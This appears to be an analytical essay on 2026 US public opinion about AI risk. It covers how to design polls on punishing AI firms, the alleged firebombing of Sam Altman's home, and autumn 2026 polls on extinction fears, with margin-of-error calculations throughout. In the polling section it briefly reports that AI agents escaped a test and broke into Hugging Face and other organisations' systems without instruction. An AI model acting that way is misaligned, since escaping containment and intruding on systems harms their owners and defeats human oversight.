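The University of Maryland tried to avoid this last problem in a 2024 survey by having 3,610 voters read arguments on both sides before giving their views. People who still support a proposal after reading a good argument against it probably hold their view more firmly. Reading both sides also makes a survey a little more like a real political debate, in which companies would argue against a liability law. But it doesn't separate support for compensation from support for punishment unless the proposals distinguish the two.

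Three quarters of voters in the AIPI poll also said it should be illegal to use deepfakes to try to influence elections, and 81% approved of a federal decision to make AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal. These bans would mainly punish people who misuse AI, not the companies that develop it.

### Testing support for punishment

No published experiment seems to have varied how the dangers of AI are described to people and then measured whether they want AI companies punished. No public poll from 2026 seems to ask separately about fines, prison terms for executives and penalties for breaking a ban. Recent polls on slowing or pausing AI are about precaution rather than punishment. Lima and colleagues measured whether people wanted to punish various parties, including manufacturers, but they varied how autonomous a machine was and not how dangerous AI seemed in general.

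Researchers could fill much of this gap by extending Lundgren and Tallberg's design. Each proposal would also include a randomly assigned penalty for companies that break the rules: a warning, a fine or prison for their executives. Before seeing the proposals, participants would read the extinction version of the Meridale story, the hospital version or something unrelated to AI. If the extinction version made people choose safety more often but did not change which penalties they preferred, that would be good evidence that fear of AI increases support for precaution but not for punishment.

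However, some people may want harsh penalties only as a deterrent. To find out who wants punishment for its own sake, researchers could add that Meridale has compensated the patients and is giving up AI for good, and that the regulator would keep any fine secret. Such a fine would not help the patients or deter Meridale or anyone else, so people who still wanted it would presumably think the company deserved to suffer.

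## The 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. It set fire to an exterior gate but hurt nobody. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas who had written about human extinction by AI. Commentators argued about who had provoked the attack, and some blamed warnings about extinction. None of the experiments on AI messages can settle the argument, because none measured whether a message makes people more willing to use violence.

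### What prosecutors allege

*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the federal allegations. Moreno-Gama allegedly travelled from Texas to kill Altman and attacked his home. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police say they found a document on him that argued against AI, called for the killing of AI executives and investors, and listed names and addresses. He is presumed innocent unless convicted.

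Prosecutors say Moreno-Gama "admitted" in the document to trying to kill Altman. But he was carrying it when police arrested him, and one part addressed Altman in case Altman survived. He presumably wrote at least that part before the attack, which would make it a statement of intent rather than a confession.

Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that the eight state charges against Moreno-Gama carry penalties from 19 years to life in prison. They include two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to all eight on 5 May. The federal charges carry up to 20 years for explosives and up to 10 years for an unregistered firearm.

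Some news reports made the government's position sound firmer than it was. In the press release, US Attorney Craig Missakian said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed it was meant to change public policy or coerce officials. The Associated Press quoted him without that condition, though he may have put it differently at the press conference. FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* reported that federal authorities were already labelling it domestic terrorism.

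Police have also looked into whether Moreno-Gama had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) cites a San Francisco Chronicle report that police wanted to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

### The suspect's mental health

Moreno-Gama's lawyers say he was in "an acute mental health crisis" and call the case a property crime at best, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). His parents said he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems (Newsday, 2026). His lawyer has also said he is autistic (1News, 2026), but autism is a developmental condition, distinct from the psychosis the defence describes.

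At a bail hearing in May, reported in Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*, the defence said that Moreno-Gama had sought treatment for problems including psychosis, had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had received more than one diagnosis. The prosecutor replied that he had planned the attack for weeks, and complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report. Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously mentally ill but kept him in custody to protect the public.

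In June his lawyers were seeking mental-health diversion, which lets some defendants receive treatment instead of being prosecuted. By 8 July they were not pursuing it for now, although the court heard that he had a qualifying diagnosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial. There seem to be no public reports of a trial or verdict since then.

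The defence and prosecution accounts are more compatible than they sound, because someone with psychosis can still plan for weeks. What Moreno-Gama read could also have influenced him even if he was mentally ill. He had joined an online forum about the dangers of AI roughly two years before the attack, so his interest in the subject probably came before the crisis, though an illness can begin long before anyone treats it. Perhaps he held the same beliefs peacefully until he became ill. The illness may also have made him fixate on AI when he might otherwise have lost interest.

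### What he had written

Moreno-Gama published six long posts on his blog between January and March, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). In one, he compared building advanced AI to a powerful civilisation meeting a weaker one, which often ended in conquest and genocide. He thought humanity was taking this risk because "a few insecure men at the top decided so". Later in the post, he praised people willing to fight for their ideas.

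This post combined an extinction frame with an attribution of responsibility. Appraisal theory links anger to blame, so the sentence about the men at the top would be more likely to be associated with hostility than the sentences about extinction. But blame is hard to separate from fear of extinction, because anyone who believes that AI will kill everyone can easily find out who runs the companies building it, even if the article that convinced them names nobody.

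### Two shootings in the same week

Two other incidents happened within days of the firebombing, and news reports sometimes mention them together.

| Date | What happened | Public evidence of a motive | Arrests reported in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Someone fired 13 shots into the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a city councilman | A note on the doorstep reading "No Data Centers" | None |
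| 10 April | Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home | The suspect's writing about extinction and AI executives | One |
| 12 April | Someone fired a shot from a moving car outside Altman's home | None | Two |

The shot outside Altman's home may have had nothing to do with AI. Police arrested the two suspects for negligent discharge of a firearm, according to The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing*. People can commit that offence without aiming at anyone. Counting this incident as a second attack on Altman would make hostility towards him look more widespread than the evidence shows.

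The Indianapolis shooting is a better comparison. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026) reports that Gibson had supported a proposed data centre in his district and that his eight-year-old son was at home. If the note gives the real motive, the attacker was angry about a local building project, which had little to do with fear of extinction. Residents may worry about a data centre's effect on their electricity bills, for example, without having any view on whether AI will escape human control. But with no suspect identified, the note was the only public evidence of a motive.

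### What people blamed

Altman first suspected that an article about him may have contributed to the attack. In a blog post written hours afterward, he recalled that someone had warned him that an "incendiary" article was making things more dangerous for him at a time of great anxiety about AI, NDTV reports. He had brushed the warning aside but now thought he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives", according to SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026). He was apparently referring to The New Yorker's investigation of him, for which reporters spoke to more than 100 people. He later said "incendiary" had been a bad choice of word.

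The article is unlikely to have set off the attack, because it came out only days beforehand and the prosecutor says Moreno-Gama had been planning for weeks. Hotel records described by Maxwell also suggest that Moreno-Gama had checked in to a San Francisco hotel by 6 April. He could have read the article there and become more determined, but there seems to be no public evidence that he read it.

Altman's broader plea to "de-escalate the rhetoric" is harder to assess. He wrote that fear of AI is justified and that much criticism of the industry comes from sincere concern, and he did not ask critics to be quiet. Some criticism that names an executive is accurate and useful to the public, so a general rule against making people angry at executives would protect those who deserve criticism.

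Other accounts put the suspect's fear of extinction first. The Decoder initially reported Altman's suspicion about the article, but after the suspect's blog was discovered, it ran a headline saying that extinction fears had probably motivated the suspect. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, described the court documents under a headline that called him an "AI doomer", a dismissive name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe.

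Extinction warnings could plausibly lead to violence, because someone convinced that a company is about to kill everyone, including their own family, may think almost anything is justified to stop it. Campaigners can reply that violence isn't justified even if the warning is true. Killing one executive would not stop his company, let alone its competitors, and it would discredit the people asking for laws that might stop them all. This is a good argument, but a frightened or psychotic reader may never consider it.

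Campaign groups that warn of extinction from AI condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation have no place in the debate. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of advanced AI, said that Moreno-Gama had joined its public forum about two years earlier, posted 34 messages and had no other involvement. In December, a moderator found one of his messages, about it being time to act, ambiguous and warned him that the group bans people who call for violence. PauseAI banned him after the attack.

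PauseAI has an interest in playing down Moreno-Gama's involvement, but its account includes unflattering details, such as the warning and a moderator's decision to start deleting his messages. According to PauseAI, the deletions were part of its standard procedure for a ban, and the moderator stopped on realising that investigators might need the messages. The group also argues that people with legitimate concerns are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful way to express them. That may be true of some people, but Moreno-Gama had access to a peaceful group for two years.

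The New Republic condemns the violence but puts more of the blame on the AI industry. It argues that Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, have for years predicted either human extinction or mass unemployment, while most Americans worry about rent, food prices and insecure work. Data centres also raise electricity bills, and in Virginia, which has many of them, forecasters expect household rates to rise by up to 25% by 2030.

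This argument combines two explanations. If executives' predictions of extinction frightened Moreno-Gama, then extinction warnings did contribute to the attack, and the only dispute is over who issued them. The economic explanation fits the Indianapolis note better than it fits the published excerpts of Moreno-Gama's writing, which concern extinction and the people he held responsible for it. He studied at a community college and worked part-time at a pizzeria, but many people in similar circumstances don't resent AI companies.

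The New Republic's evidence about public opinion is also mixed. Its strongest evidence of anger is a Gallup survey in which the share of Generation Z who felt angry about AI rose from 22% to 31%, while the share who felt excited fell from 36% to 22%. It also cites Stanford's AI Index, in which 73% of experts but only 23% of the public were positive about AI's long-term effect on jobs. The Associated Press instead cited the same report's finding that most people think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Neither the anger nor the pessimism shows that people approve of attacks, and the Instagram users who seemed to enjoy the news were self-selected.

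### Why one attacker cannot show an average effect

Moreno-Gama, who is accused of attacking Altman, had read about extinction. This doesn't show that the reading caused the attack, because the case is being examined only after an attack happened. To find out whether extinction warnings make violence more likely, researchers would need to compare the rate of attacks among people who have read them with the rate among similar people who haven't.

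Suppose that 100 million of roughly 270 million American adults have read an extinction warning and that these warnings have no effect on violence. If one adult then attacks an AI executive, the chance that he has read such a warning is

100/270 ≈ 37%

so finding one on his computer would be unsurprising. The real figure is probably much higher than 37%, because anyone who chooses an AI executive as a target is likely to have read a lot about AI. The discovery would be just as unsurprising if reading about AI had shaped his choice of target but not his willingness to attack someone.

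Without extinction warnings, Moreno-Gama might have stayed at home, or become fixated on a politician or a neighbour. His explanation, if he gives one at trial, would help show what he believed at the time. But people are often wrong about what caused their behaviour, and a defendant has reasons to choose his words carefully.

SFist mentions a peaceful demonstration outside the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic by a group called Stop the AI Race, whose members had presumably heard many of the same warnings. The demonstration is consistent with extinction warnings occasionally making people violent, though not with the view, which few people hold, that they usually do.

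### How a small effect could still matter

A message that barely affects the average reader could still have serious consequences if it reaches enough people. Suppose that hostility towards AI executives follows a normal distribution, and that only people more than 4 standard deviations above the average, about 32 in every million, would consider violence. If an article makes all its readers 0.1 standard deviations more hostile, the threshold is only 3.9 standard deviations above their new average, and about 48 readers in every million are beyond it.

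The average has hardly moved, but the number of people who would consider violence has risen by half. If 50 million people read the article, the increase is

50 × (48 − 32) = 800 people

Nearly all of them would still never attack anyone, but it might take only one.

This example depends heavily on its assumptions. Real attitudes may not follow a bell curve so far from the average, and an article may affect potentially violent people differently from everyone else. They might ignore it, or it might persuade them to join a campaign instead. The average effect could also be zero even if the article calmed many readers and pushed a few toward violence.

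Survey experiments are too small to help much here. The three studies by Hoes and Gilardi had 10,800 participants in total, and if 32 people in a million are beyond the threshold, the expected number in that sample is about 0.3. Researchers could learn more from threats against AI companies, which are probably much more common than attacks. They could compare the number of threats before and after major news stories, though a story about extinction might appear in the same week as a new AI product, making their effects hard to separate. They could also compare people who made threats with other members of the same online forums, to see whether the two groups differed in what they had read or in their mental health.

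Extinction warnings could lead a few people to violence, but so could other messages that reach millions, such as a critical profile of an executive, a prediction of mass unemployment or an advertisement about children harmed by chatbots. Objecting to only one of these messages for this reason would be inconsistent without evidence that it is more dangerous than the others. If AI could cause human extinction, the risk of warning people also has to be weighed against the risk of not warning them.

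### Surveys on whether violence is justified

There seem to be no public surveys on whether Americans think violence against AI executives or their property is justified. Such a survey would be easy to get wrong, because very few people think it is justified and careless answers can easily outnumber sincere ones.

Suppose that 1% of people sincerely think that attacking an AI executive's home is justified, and that 6% of respondents click "yes" or "no" at random to finish the survey quickly. The survey will then find that

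0.94 × 1% + 0.06 × 50% ≈ 3.9%

of respondents support such attacks. About three quarters of these apparent supporters never read the question properly. A journalist could report that one in 25 Americans supports attacks on AI executives when the true figure is one in 100.

Pollsters can reduce this error by including questions that detect inattention. They might tell people to choose a particular option, or ask whether they have done something almost nobody has done, such as piloting a submarine. If respondents who fail these checks are also far more likely to approve of violence, pollsters should suspect that much of the approval is careless. Removing those respondents helps, but it may also remove some sincere extremists, who could be less patient with surveys.

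In a survey experiment, careless answers make a real difference between randomly assigned groups harder to detect, though they don't create a false one. If an article raised sincere support for violence from 1% to 2%, an experiment with only attentive participants would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If 6% of participants answered at random, it would need about 7,500 in each group.

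The question's wording is also ambiguous. "Violence" could mean anything from smashing a camera to murder, and "justified" could mean morally right or merely understandable. It would be better to describe a specific act and ask what sentence the attacker should receive. Someone who calls the attack on Altman's home understandable may still oppose it and want a long prison term for the attacker.

A good experiment would also separate apocalyptic language from dehumanising language, which describes people as vermin, parasites or monsters. Apocalyptic language might make violence seem necessary, while dehumanising language might make the victim seem not to matter. Extinction warnings are apocalyptic, but they don't have to dehumanise anyone. No published experiment seems to have tested whether either kind of language affects support for violence against people who work in AI.

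To test both, researchers could randomly vary whether the Meridale story says the company's next agent might kill everyone or only disable another hospital's booking system, and whether it calls the executives parasites or only names them. Participants would then read that someone had set fire to the chief executive's gate, and choose a sentence for the attacker. If the threat of extinction shortened the sentences only when the executives were also called parasites, campaigners could keep warning about extinction and leave out the insults. If it shortened them either way, the warning itself would be contributing to leniency toward the attacker.

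## US polls during the alarm of September and October 2026

The autumn of 2026 offers better evidence than a single attacker of how most people respond to warnings about AI. Americans heard many such warnings within a few weeks, some of them from people who build AI, and pollsters ran at least seven national surveys in September and October. There was no control group that missed the news, but Quinnipiac and Reuters/Ipsos had asked some of the same questions earlier, which makes it possible to check whether opinion changed.

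### The news and the polling dates

In July, OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had escaped a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Agents from large AI companies also broke into the sites of other firms, research institutions and government agencies, as Pointer recounts in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026). In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly because he feared AI could wipe out humanity. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people panicked online after learning that AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. Company leaders then called for a slowdown, and by 25 September OpenAI had paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press.

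The London firm Public First polled Americans for Politico, and YouGov polled them for CBS News and The Economist. Ipsos polled for Reuters and also ran a poll for ABC News and The Washington Post. Quinnipiac University ran its own polling, as did AP-NORC, a joint centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

| Date (2026) | News | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI admits that its agents hacked Hugging Face | |
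| August | | Reuters/Ipsos, earlier poll |
| By 9 September | Coxon resigns from Anthropic | |
| 12 September | Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for a slower pace, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agree | |
| 13–15 September | | Politico/Public First (2,064 adults) |
| 16–18 September | | CBS/YouGov (2,051) |
| 17–20 September | | Reuters/Ipsos (1,277) |
| 18–21 September | | Economist/YouGov |
| 24–28 September | OpenAI pauses training and drops the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model | AP-NORC (2,140) |
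| 29 September | AI companies sign a voluntary safety accord at the White House | |
| 30 September | | Quinnipiac publishes its September poll |
| 9–13 October | | ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos (2,545) |

Politico, CBS and Reuters had finished interviewing before OpenAI's pause became public, so their results can't reflect it. AP-NORC was interviewing people as the news came out.

The Straits Times reports that 69% of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had been following how large AI firms wanted slower development and closer oversight. The warnings thus reached far more people than any experiment has, but these people also heard about actual break-ins, which could themselves explain any rise in worry.

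### Why the figures run from 33% to 73%

Three of the polls included a question on whether AI might end humanity, and their headline figures differ widely. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the details of Politico's question, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reprints ABC's report. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), published in November, gives the wording of Quinnipiac's question.

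| Poll | What people judged | Answers counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | How concerned they were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | Very concerned (38%), somewhat concerned (35%) | 73% |
| Politico/Public First | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Almost certain (17%), significant (20%), moderate (26%) | 63% |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | The risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | High risk | 33% |

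Most of the gap comes from how many answer choices each total includes. Without "somewhat concerned" and "moderate", Quinnipiac's figure falls to 38% and Politico's to 37%, both close to ABC's 33%. The match may be partly luck, because "very concerned" and "high risk" don't mean the same thing. Still, the polls suggest that about a third of Americans were seriously alarmed and another third or so saw some danger.

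Answers to a question about concern also depend on both how likely people think an event is and how bad it would be. Someone who thinks AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone may be very concerned but probably wouldn't call the risk high. Roser takes Quinnipiac's 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That is fair only if "risk" includes remote possibilities, which the words "could potentially" in the question encourage people to consider.

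Some wordings also take the danger for granted. After an earlier poll on extinction, YouGov changed its method so that people did not have to assume that AI could end humanity. It first asked how likely this was, then asked only those who had not called it impossible how concerned they were. It also listed AI with eight other possible causes of extinction to avoid singling it out.

ABC's pollsters also asked about several other dangers. Of those polled, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions and 54% that inequality would grow. People rating such a list may save "high" for the dangers that seem most likely, in which case fewer would rate extinction a high risk than if the pollsters had asked about it alone.

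Differences in sampling matter less here. Quinnipiac dials random telephone numbers and ABC's poll used a randomly recruited panel, yet these two polls produced the highest and the lowest figures on extinction. Roser leaves out polls of online volunteers because they can be badly wrong. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but only 3% did when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel.

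Wording has a similar effect on more general questions. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in September found that 39% of respondents thought AI was having a negative impact on society. Three weeks later, an ABC poll found that 57% called it bad for society. Opinion probably did not worsen that much in between. Half of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or gave no answer, whereas nearly everyone in the ABC poll chose good or bad.

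Even people who expect a catastrophe may not give it much thought. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken from 29 May to 3 June, in which 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The 25% who thought extinction likely but did not name AI were more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. The title is a little unfair to them, since people can care about extinction but worry more about paying the rent.

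### Whether three points is a real change

The 39% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll was up from 36% in August and the highest since the pollsters began asking in March. The timing fits the idea that the September news made people more negative, but the change is small enough to be an accident of who took part.

If the August poll also had 1,277 respondents, the standard error of the change is

√(0.39 × 0.61/1,277 + 0.36 × 0.64/1,277) ≈ 0.019

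so the 95% margin is about 3.8 percentage points. The true change could therefore be anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of nearly 7. If opinion had not moved at all, two such polls would still differ by 3 points or more about one time in eight.

The real margin is probably wider, because weighting the answers makes the results less precise. AP-NORC reports a margin of 2.9 points on a single percentage for its poll of 2,140 people, while a random sample of that size would have a margin of 2.1. If weighting affected the Reuters/Ipsos polls as much, the margin on the change would be about 5 points.

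A record high is only slightly stronger evidence. If the pollsters asked this question once a month from March to September, the last of the seven results would have a one-in-seven chance of being the highest even if opinion never changed. They would need about 4,100 people in each poll to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 36% to 39%. A rise of 3 points is still the best single estimate, and it would mean several million more adults had come to see AI as harmful.

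### Opinion was already moving before September

Americans had become more negative about AI well before Coxon resigned. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in June, up from 37% in 2021. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the increase came in the first two years, but concern among adults under 30 kept rising and had reached 55%.

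Other pollsters found a sharper change in the year before the alarm. Birnbaum (2026) reports in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* that the share who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that the share who thought AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a Gallup and Bentley University survey. Gallup (2026) notes that attitudes had been improving for two years before that rise.

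| Opinion | Before September 2026 | After the September news |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% |
| AI has a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August 2026 | 39% |
| AI is developing too fast (Pew, then AP-NORC) | 63% in February 2026 | 64% |

The Quinnipiac result is the best evidence against a large effect of the news, because Quinnipiac asked about the same opinion both times. The March poll had a margin of 3.3 points. If the September poll's margin was the same, the margin on the change is

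√(3.3² + 3.3²) ≈ 4.7 points

so the result is compatible with a rise of up to about 3 points, but not with another jump like the one in the previous year.

The figures on the pace of development are harder to compare. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) shows that 16% were not sure, whereas the figures in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), AP-NORC's own account, leave almost no room for undecided respondents. Because so many people in Pew's poll were undecided, the true trend could have been up or down. In May, though, 71% had already told The Economist's pollsters that AI was moving too fast, according to TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*. It would therefore be wrong to present AP-NORC's 64% as a reaction to the September news.

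Some evidence points the other way. YouGov titled its report on the Economist poll of 18 to 21 September *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Also, Quinnipiac's repeated question was about daily life, and a warning about extinction could easily change people's views of AI's long-term dangers without changing what they expect from the chatbot on their phone.

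Quinnipiac does not seem to have asked about human survival before September, so it is unclear whether its 73% was a rise. Earlier polls don't settle this because they asked different questions. YouGov had found 41% concerned that a technology would end the human race, but its question did not single out AI and asked whether this "will" happen, not whether it could. In May 2023, 61% of Americans said AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023), close to the 63% in Politico's poll more than three years later. Many people apparently accepted the possibility within six months of ChatGPT's release, so there were fewer left for the later warnings to persuade.

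Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed Americans who said they were angry about AI had also risen, from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Some of that rise could be a reaction to the Hugging Face hack in July, but the August survey came before the extinction debate in September. Repeating the question in October would have shown whether anger rose further after that debate.

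Concern about extinction is only one possible reason for any rise in negative views of AI in September. The midterm campaign was also under way that autumn, and candidates were arguing about data centres and jobs. Common Dreams cites an AP poll in which about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025.

Democrats were more worried than Republicans in every autumn poll that reported results by party, though the gap varied. Among 2024 voters, 70% of Kamala Harris's supporters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In ABC's poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. President Trump called the warnings a hoax, which may have made some Republicans doubt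 them, but Pew had already found Democrats more concerned in June, by 56% to 49%. In late 2024, Democrats had been more confident than Republicans that AI would act in the public interest, so they had changed their minds before the alarm.

There seem to be no major polls from November yet on whether concern lasted. The most recent of the five surveys Roser compared on 16 November was ABC's from October.

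### Fear of people who misuse AI

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so by themselves. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% had no opinion. Misuse by humans ranked first even though the news in July was about AI agents that broke into computer systems without being told to, and Coxon's warning was about extinction. CBS News found the same order, with most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people and an even larger share worried about people misusing them.

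A computer scientist at Quinnipiac concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about misuse. The question shows which danger more people would put first, but not how much more they worry about it, because it counts someone slightly more worried about misuse the same as someone who thinks runaway AI is a fantasy.

Misuse may be easier to imagine because people already know about scams and deepfakes. Many also doubt that AI will become clever enough to take over. Android Central (2025) reported on an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults under a headline saying that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. In the same poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Someone could hold both beliefs if they expected a government or a terrorist to use AI to destroy humanity. Some of the 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival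 may therefore have been thinking of a weapon rather than an AI that escapes control.

Misuse gives people a human culprit to be angry at, but that culprit may be the user rather than the company that built the AI.

People can also have ordinary worries about AI alongside apocalyptic ones. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota quoted in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), said he worried most that self-driving trucks would take his job. He also brought up the film *The Terminator* and said there was nothing he could do to control AI.

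### More support for slowing down than for stopping

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing down AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing. Quinnipiac offered four options for what AI companies should do. Slowing down was the most popular, with 47%, and another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. More than three quarters of respondents chose one of these two options.

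Politico's poll seemed to find more support for stopping. In it, 48% said that AI was already "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce risks, while 31% wanted it to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. But the only other option was to say they didn't know, so many people who wanted to slow down but not stop may have picked the pause. The phrase "good enough" could also have lowered support for a pause, since a person might want one for safety reasons but still wish that AI were better at diagnosing cancer.

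In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. The difference between 30%, 48% and nearly two-thirds probably reflects the options and wording more than any change of mind. Quinnipiac's lower figure is the best guide to how many voters would accept a real pause, because a slowdown would also be an option in any real debate.

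Oversight was more popular than a slowdown or a pause. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 9% opposed it. In ABC's poll, two-thirds said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI, including 54% of Republicans. These questions didn't specify who would write the standards or how strict they would be, so people who would disagree about an actual law can give the same answer. Before September, people already wanted more regulation. Rutgers found that 59% favoured strict regulation and 25% minimal regulation, and Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026) reported that three quarters of respondents to the March survey said the federal government was not doing enough.

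### Distrust of AI company leaders

Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (29% had little and 45% had none at all), while 21% had some and only 3% had a lot. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, a similar majority of 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and most people wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

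These leaders were also the source of many warnings about extinction, so one might expect the public to dismiss what they said. Politico's poll suggests otherwise. About half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make their products seem more powerful. If both polls describe the same public, at least

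74% + 50% − 100% = 24%

of Americans distrust AI leaders but believe that their warnings are sincere. There is nothing contradictory about this. People often believe someone who says something against his own interests, and a chief executive who calls his product deadly may sound honest about the danger while seeming reckless for building it.

That impression of recklessness might make people more hostile, but nobody seems to have tested this in the autumn polls. Pollsters would need to report trust separately for people who think the warnings are sincere and people who think they are marketing.

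It is also unclear whether the September news reduced trust. Quinnipiac's poll gives only one reading of trust in AI leaders, and trust in the industry was already low. In the Gallup and Bentley survey from May, only 27% of respondents trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. That question covers any company that uses AI, including banks and supermarkets, so the result can't serve as a baseline for trust in OpenAI or Anthropic.

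Some politicians called for punishment. According to the journalist David Sirota, quoted in Common Dreams, Senator Chris Van Hollen said that AI "oligarchs" should be civilly and criminally liable under existing laws. The published results of the autumn polls do not seem to include any question about fines or prosecutions, so they don't measure how many Americans agree with him. Distrust alone is poor evidence that they do, because a person who doesn't trust Altman or Amodei to check their own systems may simply want an independent inspector to do it.
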